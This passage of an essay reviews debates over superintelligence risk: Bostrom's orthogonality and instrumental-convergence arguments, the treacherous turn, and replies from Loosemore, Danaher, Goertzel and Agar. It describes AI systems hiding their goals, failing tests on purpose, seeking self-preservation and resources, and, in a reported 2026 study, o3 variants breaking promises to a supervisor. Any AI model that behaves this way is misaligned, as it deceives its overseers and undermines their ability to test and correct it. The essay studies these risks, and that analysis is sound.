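| Put everyone on a dopamine drip | 98 | 2 |
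| Improve health care and give people more free time | 70 | 90 |

If the AI pursues measured happiness, it chooses the drip. It knows that the plan scores 2 for intention, but it doesn't use that score to decide. An AI with the same intelligence and information that pursues fit with the makers' intention chooses health care and free time instead.

An AI that knew it was fallible might still choose the drip. Suppose it allows a 10% chance that it has misjudged the drip and that people would get no happiness from it. The drip's expected score falls from 98 to 88.2, still well above 70. The AI would have to put the chance of failure at about 29% before it changed its mind. Even then, its doubt would be about whether the drip worked, and the makers' horror at a drip that did work would still not affect the score.

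A blend of the two scores does better, but only if intention gets at least about 24% of the weight. Below that, the drip still scores highest. A real AI would also need a way to measure intention. If it used the makers' approval after the event, it could rewire their brains and raise the drip's intention score from 2 to 100. Yudkowsky's objection to the checking code applies here too, and so does Loosemore's reply that the score should depend on what the makers say before anyone touches their brains.

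Loosemore's argument holds for a machine that aims at what its makers meant. Their protest would be excellent evidence that it had made a mistake, and ignoring them would be foolish by the machine's own standards. He was also right that designers need not rely entirely on one number. But he assumed the machine would already be pursuing what its makers meant, which Bensinger thought was difficult to achieve. Bensinger showed that a clever machine could know its makers' wishes and disregard them, but he did not show how often real methods of building AI would produce such a machine.

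### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can now test part of this on real systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that rewarded high scores and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding job. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it believed that the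 grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, which the researchers admit they picked for effect, the late model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then planned its deception anyway. This supports Bensinger's point that a trained model can know what its developers want and act on something else, at least on the tasks tested and without safety training. The results also suggest that replacing logic with neural networks is not enough to make a machine do what its developers intended, but they do not test Loosemore's design. o3 is a neural network trained towards whatever a grader scored highly, whereas Loosemore wanted motives that rest on many weak constraints instead of a single score.

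## Answers to Bostrom's Superintelligence

On 24 July 2014 IEET's site published Loosemore's long paper on the dopamine drip. Three days later John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, began a series about Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on his own blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. In the series index, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (0)* (2014), Danaher called the book "something of a relief", because until then most of the debate had taken place on internet forums. IEET's *Senior Fellows* page lists Danaher, who also writes for the institute, but it is unclear whether IEET's site carried the series.

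The institute's journal, which had its own editors, published two longer answers after Notaro left. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems, wrote *Superintelligence* (2015), which shares the book's title. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in Wellington, wrote *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016).

All three writers criticised Bostrom, but the institute had not ignored the danger. In 2008 Bostrom, then its chair, helped organise a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford. The last day was to cover new technologies such as superintelligent machines, according to IEET's *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008). In Notaro's time the institute was lead sponsor of the June 2014 meeting in Piedmont, the *Global existential risks and radical futures conference*, which Hank Pellissier produced with Alexey Turchin, founder of Stop Existential Risks. According to IEET's report on the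 day, *Global Catastrophic Risk conference*, the speakers kept reminding one another that ageing was still the greatest threat to each of them. In 2016 IEET counted the mitigation of catastrophic risks among its five major programmes. The site may also have run essays in Notaro's time that took Bostrom's side. Searches found none, but they return very little of the old site.

### The argument for catastrophe

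Bostrom first argues that an AI that is good at AI research can improve itself quickly, because each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so the first superintelligence might get too far ahead for anyone to resist it. What it would then do depends on its goals, and the orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at getting what one wants, which is not the same as wisdom. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, gave the example of someone as clever as Einstein whose only aim in life is to count the blades of grass in a yard, which would be very odd but not impossible.

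Bostrom also argues that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, a claim he calls instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, a machine will probably achieve more of it if it stays switched on, keeps that goal intact and acquires more resources. Even a machine that sounds harmless, such as one that counts grass, could wipe us out without any hostility, because human bodies consist of usable atoms and people depend on land and energy that the machine could put to other uses.

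Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, argues that testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only if it behaves could fail because of what he calls the treacherous turn. An unfriendly AI that understands its situation has the same reason to behave well as a friendly one, because good behaviour gets it released. It might also fail the harder tests on purpose so that its makers underestimate it. An AI could also begin plotting only later. Bostrom imagines one that aims to please its sponsor and one day realises that the surest method is to turn the sponsor into "a grinning idiot". If it is still too weak to get away with this, it may keep the idea to itself until it is stronger.

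If orthogonality is true, a superintelligence may not have good goals, and if treacherous turns are possible, tests may not reveal this. This is why Bostrom considers catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", meaning that it may well happen unless someone learns to control such a machine before building it. But when Danaher laid the argument out step by step in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), he concluded only that the first superintelligence *could* have the power and the reason to cause human extinction. Bostrom's critics mostly accepted this possibility and asked how likely it was.

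### Would a cleverer machine have better goals?

Danaher devoted *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) to an objection from moral philosophy. Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts, and that anyone who truly understands one will feel moved to act on it. A superintelligence would presumably discover more facts than we have, including moral ones, and might become good because it felt moved to act on them. Danaher later admitted some sympathy with this view.

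Bostrom had three answers. The machine's final goal might be strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might become extremely good at getting what it wants without forming moral beliefs. Or it might have nothing that resembles beliefs and desires. Danaher doubted that the first answer would persuade a committed moral realist, who would say that moral truths override everything else, but he found the second harder to defeat. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong defended a slightly narrower version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, arguing that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any goal.

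Danaher advised proceeding "as if" the orthogonality thesis is true, since the philosophy is uncertain and the stakes are high. That is sensible, and it means his doubts about the thesis make almost no difference to what engineers should do.

Goertzel was less interested in whether the orthogonality thesis was true. He wrote that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal might be possible in principle, but that the laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao. He argued that people will build an AI, teach it and work alongside it rather than pick it at random from all possible minds, and that its descendants will start from there. He was just as doubtful about instrumental convergence, and compared Bostrom's list of intermediate goals to a dog's prediction that every future super-dog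 will care mainly about sex, meat and running around in fields.

Goertzel was right that we can infer little about the minds we will get from the number of possible unfriendly ones. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on getting a random mind. A goal that careful people chose and got slightly wrong would be enough, as Bensinger had told Loosemore. Goertzel also agreed with Bostrom that an AI free to rewrite itself would probably drift away from its original goals, which makes a good upbringing a much weaker safeguard. He argued that in a contest between AIs, the winners would be those that did not insist on preserving their goals, because they could build whatever successor was strongest. This is a clever objection to instrumental convergence, but it is hardly reassuring, since such a contest might also remove concern for humans.

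### What good behaviour proves

Danaher developed his worry about the treacherous turn in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, a paper for the journal *Minds and Machines*, part of which he wrote while Notaro was still managing director. The paper compared Bostrom's reasoning with a defence of belief in God. One argument against God starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer caught in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. If the suffering seems pointless, it probably is, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to judge, because God may have reasons we cannot understand. Danaher thought Bostrom reasoned in much the same way. When we see an AI behave well and want to infer that it is safe, Bostrom objects that it may have plans we cannot detect.

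This defence may leave a believer with no basis for deciding what to do. Anyone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should call an ambulance, but a sceptical theist has to allow that the child's suffering may serve some greater good. Danaher saw a similar threat of paralysis in our dealings with AI. If a machine can hide its abilities, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have been hiding theirs. Danaher did not decide whether that is absurd, in which case Bostrom should revise his idea and engineers can go on trusting careful tests, or whether Bostrom is right, in which case we should shut down all AI research and hope that we are not too late.

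There is a position between these two. A sceptical theist appeals to reasons that nobody can describe, but Bostrom says that a bad machine would behave well because it understands that it is being tested and wants to get out. Whether he is right about a particular machine depends on what that machine understands and wants.

As an invented example, suppose engineers put the chance that their AI is unfriendly at 10% before testing, and that a friendly AI would pass every test. If an unfriendly AI would not recognise the tests and would pass each one half the time, ten passes in a row reduce the chance to about 0.01%. If it would recognise every test and behave well to pass, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes. If the engineers think an unfriendly AI is equally likely to be of either kind, ten passes reduce the chance to about 5%, and further passes barely change it.

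So engineers can learn a lot from testing a machine that can't recognise a test. Nobody had good reason to think that Watson could, so its good behaviour was fair evidence. In its 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute said that AI models now often suspect they are being tested. A friendly model could notice this too, so the suspicion is not a sign of bad intent, but passing a test is now weaker evidence than it used to be.

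Goertzel agreed that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn, but he saw no reason to expect one. He suggested studying AIs less capable than humans to find the conditions that produce it. Researchers now run roughly this kind of experiment, and the deception that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 supports Goertzel's method more than his optimism. Bostrom could also reply that training away every deception a laboratory detects may produce an AI that deceives without being detected.

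### Who should build it?

Goertzel also objected to Bostrom's politics. In his view, Bostrom had restated in academic prose what Yudkowsky had been saying for years, including the idea that only a small, exceptionally gifted group could be trusted to build a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel quoted Bostrom's suggestion that an international project might have to isolate its scientists from the rest of the world, and that it could in principle be sponsored by all of humanity but employ only one scientist. The Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye told Goertzel that restricting the work to a chosen few was "the highway to tyranny", because whoever had guns and money would control the few. Hughes had made a similar complaint about volunteers in a computer lab.

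Goertzel's reading is a little unfair. Bostrom wrote "in principle" about the lone scientist, to show that many people can have a say in a project without working on it. Goertzel took this as something Bostrom was advocating, just after criticising him for treating what is possible as likely. Still, even a project backed by the whole United Nations would leave a few people in charge of an extremely powerful machine, and Tsegaye's question about who controls them needs an answer.

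Goertzel proposed open development instead, in which anyone can read, use and improve the code. He had a stake in this because he was working on OpenCog, an open-source system. He admitted that someone could copy the code and use it to build killer robots, but thought that the insight of many people, and a balance between several AIs, would probably be safer than one secret project. However, nobody can recall published code if it turns out to be dangerous.

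He also thought stopping AI would be dangerous, because advances in biology and other fields were letting fewer people do more damage and AI might be the best defence. He judged the odds of AI killing everyone to be "not that high" and the odds of it saving people from terrorists with advanced weapons to be "pretty high", but acknowledged that these were intuitions. He proposed an "AGI Nanny", a temporary AI guardian that would police dangerous technologies while people developed more advanced AI at a measured pace. He conceded that this would be a kind of police state, though he hoped for a compassionate one. But its builders would need to solve Bostrom's control problem for the nanny before they could rely on it.

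Brundage admired the book but found that it offered too little on what society should do. He thought it might be important to govern AI more democratically whether or not superintelligence arrived, because AI already affected billions of people. His view is closer to Hughes's politics than to either Bostrom's tightly controlled project or Goertzel's open code.

### Clumsy machines

Agar accepted that if a superintelligence decided to exterminate humanity, we could probably do little to stop it. But he denied that progress in AI was likely to produce one that wanted to. He thought we could reasonably expect to solve the control problem, and that delaying AI would only delay the solution.

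Agar considered the control of AI an unsolved problem that we can expect to solve, like extending the range of electric cars. The best electric car of 2015 could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody could yet build a battery that would last 600, engineers knew roughly how to get there. He contrasted this with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, an unsolved problem that no existing technology brings us closer to solving.

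Agar argued that computers were much better at thinking than at acting. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar called such machines clumsy agents and expected the first AIs with real goals of their own to be clumsy too. If a fault made a cleaning robot ram people, its makers would notice and fix it. If an AI that studied cancer decided to give people the disease, it would need to know how they would react when a computer began to recommend tobacco and sunbeds. Agar therefore expected makers to have many chances to correct their machines, as parents correct children, and expected the machines to keep one another in check as they grew more capable.

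The comparison with batteries leaves out the treacherous turn. A car's range is easy to measure, and a battery does not try to look better than it is. An AI might understand that its makers will change its goals if they discover them, and so hide those goals well before it could do serious harm. Agar's plan works if bad goals show themselves before the machine learns to conceal them. He gave good reasons to expect this of very clumsy machines, but not of machines that are clumsy only at physical tasks.

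Events since 2016 have partly supported Agar's view. AI agents developed over several years and many versions, giving developers repeated chances to correct them. Several companies now make powerful models, and none is far ahead of all the others. Brundage reported that the economist Robin Hanson had predicted something like this because he thought intelligence consists of many separate skills, with no one place to improve it. But software agents are no longer clumsy in Agar's sense. They can plan and carry out tasks online, often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, so the chances to start again may come faster than people can use them.

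Agar also expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code". Today's neural networks usually contain no such line. Developers instead retrain the network and test it again, so Danaher's question of what a passed test proves still applies. Ten years of progress have produced better ways to train and monitor AI, but not yet the reliable solution Agar expected.

Agar did not claim that the risk was zero. He compared it with a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is worth it for the exercise. AI might help to treat cancer, for example, by finding patterns in more data than any doctor could read. But joggers risk only their own lives, and whether AI is worth the risk depends on numbers that Agar did not give. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, fewer than cancer causes in a year.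 At 5%, which Danaher thought might be high enough to take seriously, the figure is 400 million. Neither figure includes future generations, and a slower approach to AI might only delay the medical benefits.

### Charismatic threats

Agar has since shifted focus from superintelligent machines to how people worry about them. In *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) accept that superintelligence is possible and ask how much we should worry about it. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. They argue that Skynet has charisma, a quality the sociologist Max Weber studied in people, and that this interferes with our judgement of risk. They connect this with the economist Robert Shiller's work on how stories spread. They also use the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have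 a finite pool of worry. If worry about Skynet uses up too much of it, too little is left for climate change, which makes a duller story. They recommend "imagination insurance" as a way to divide our worry more rationally.

They may well be right about how attention works. But claiming that the public worries too much about superintelligence requires some estimate of how dangerous it is, and a gripping story may also be true. Hughes's charge of millennialism had the same weakness. Skynet is also a poor likeness of the machine in Bostrom's book, which isn't hostile to people and behaves well until it no longer has to. The films might therefore make people worry a great deal about the wrong signs.

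Some people in the institute's circle are trying to get the public to listen to concerns about existential risks. In its May 2026 newsletter, IEET pointed readers to a London Futurists discussion of how to talk about these risks, with speakers from the AI Risk Network and Pause AI Global.
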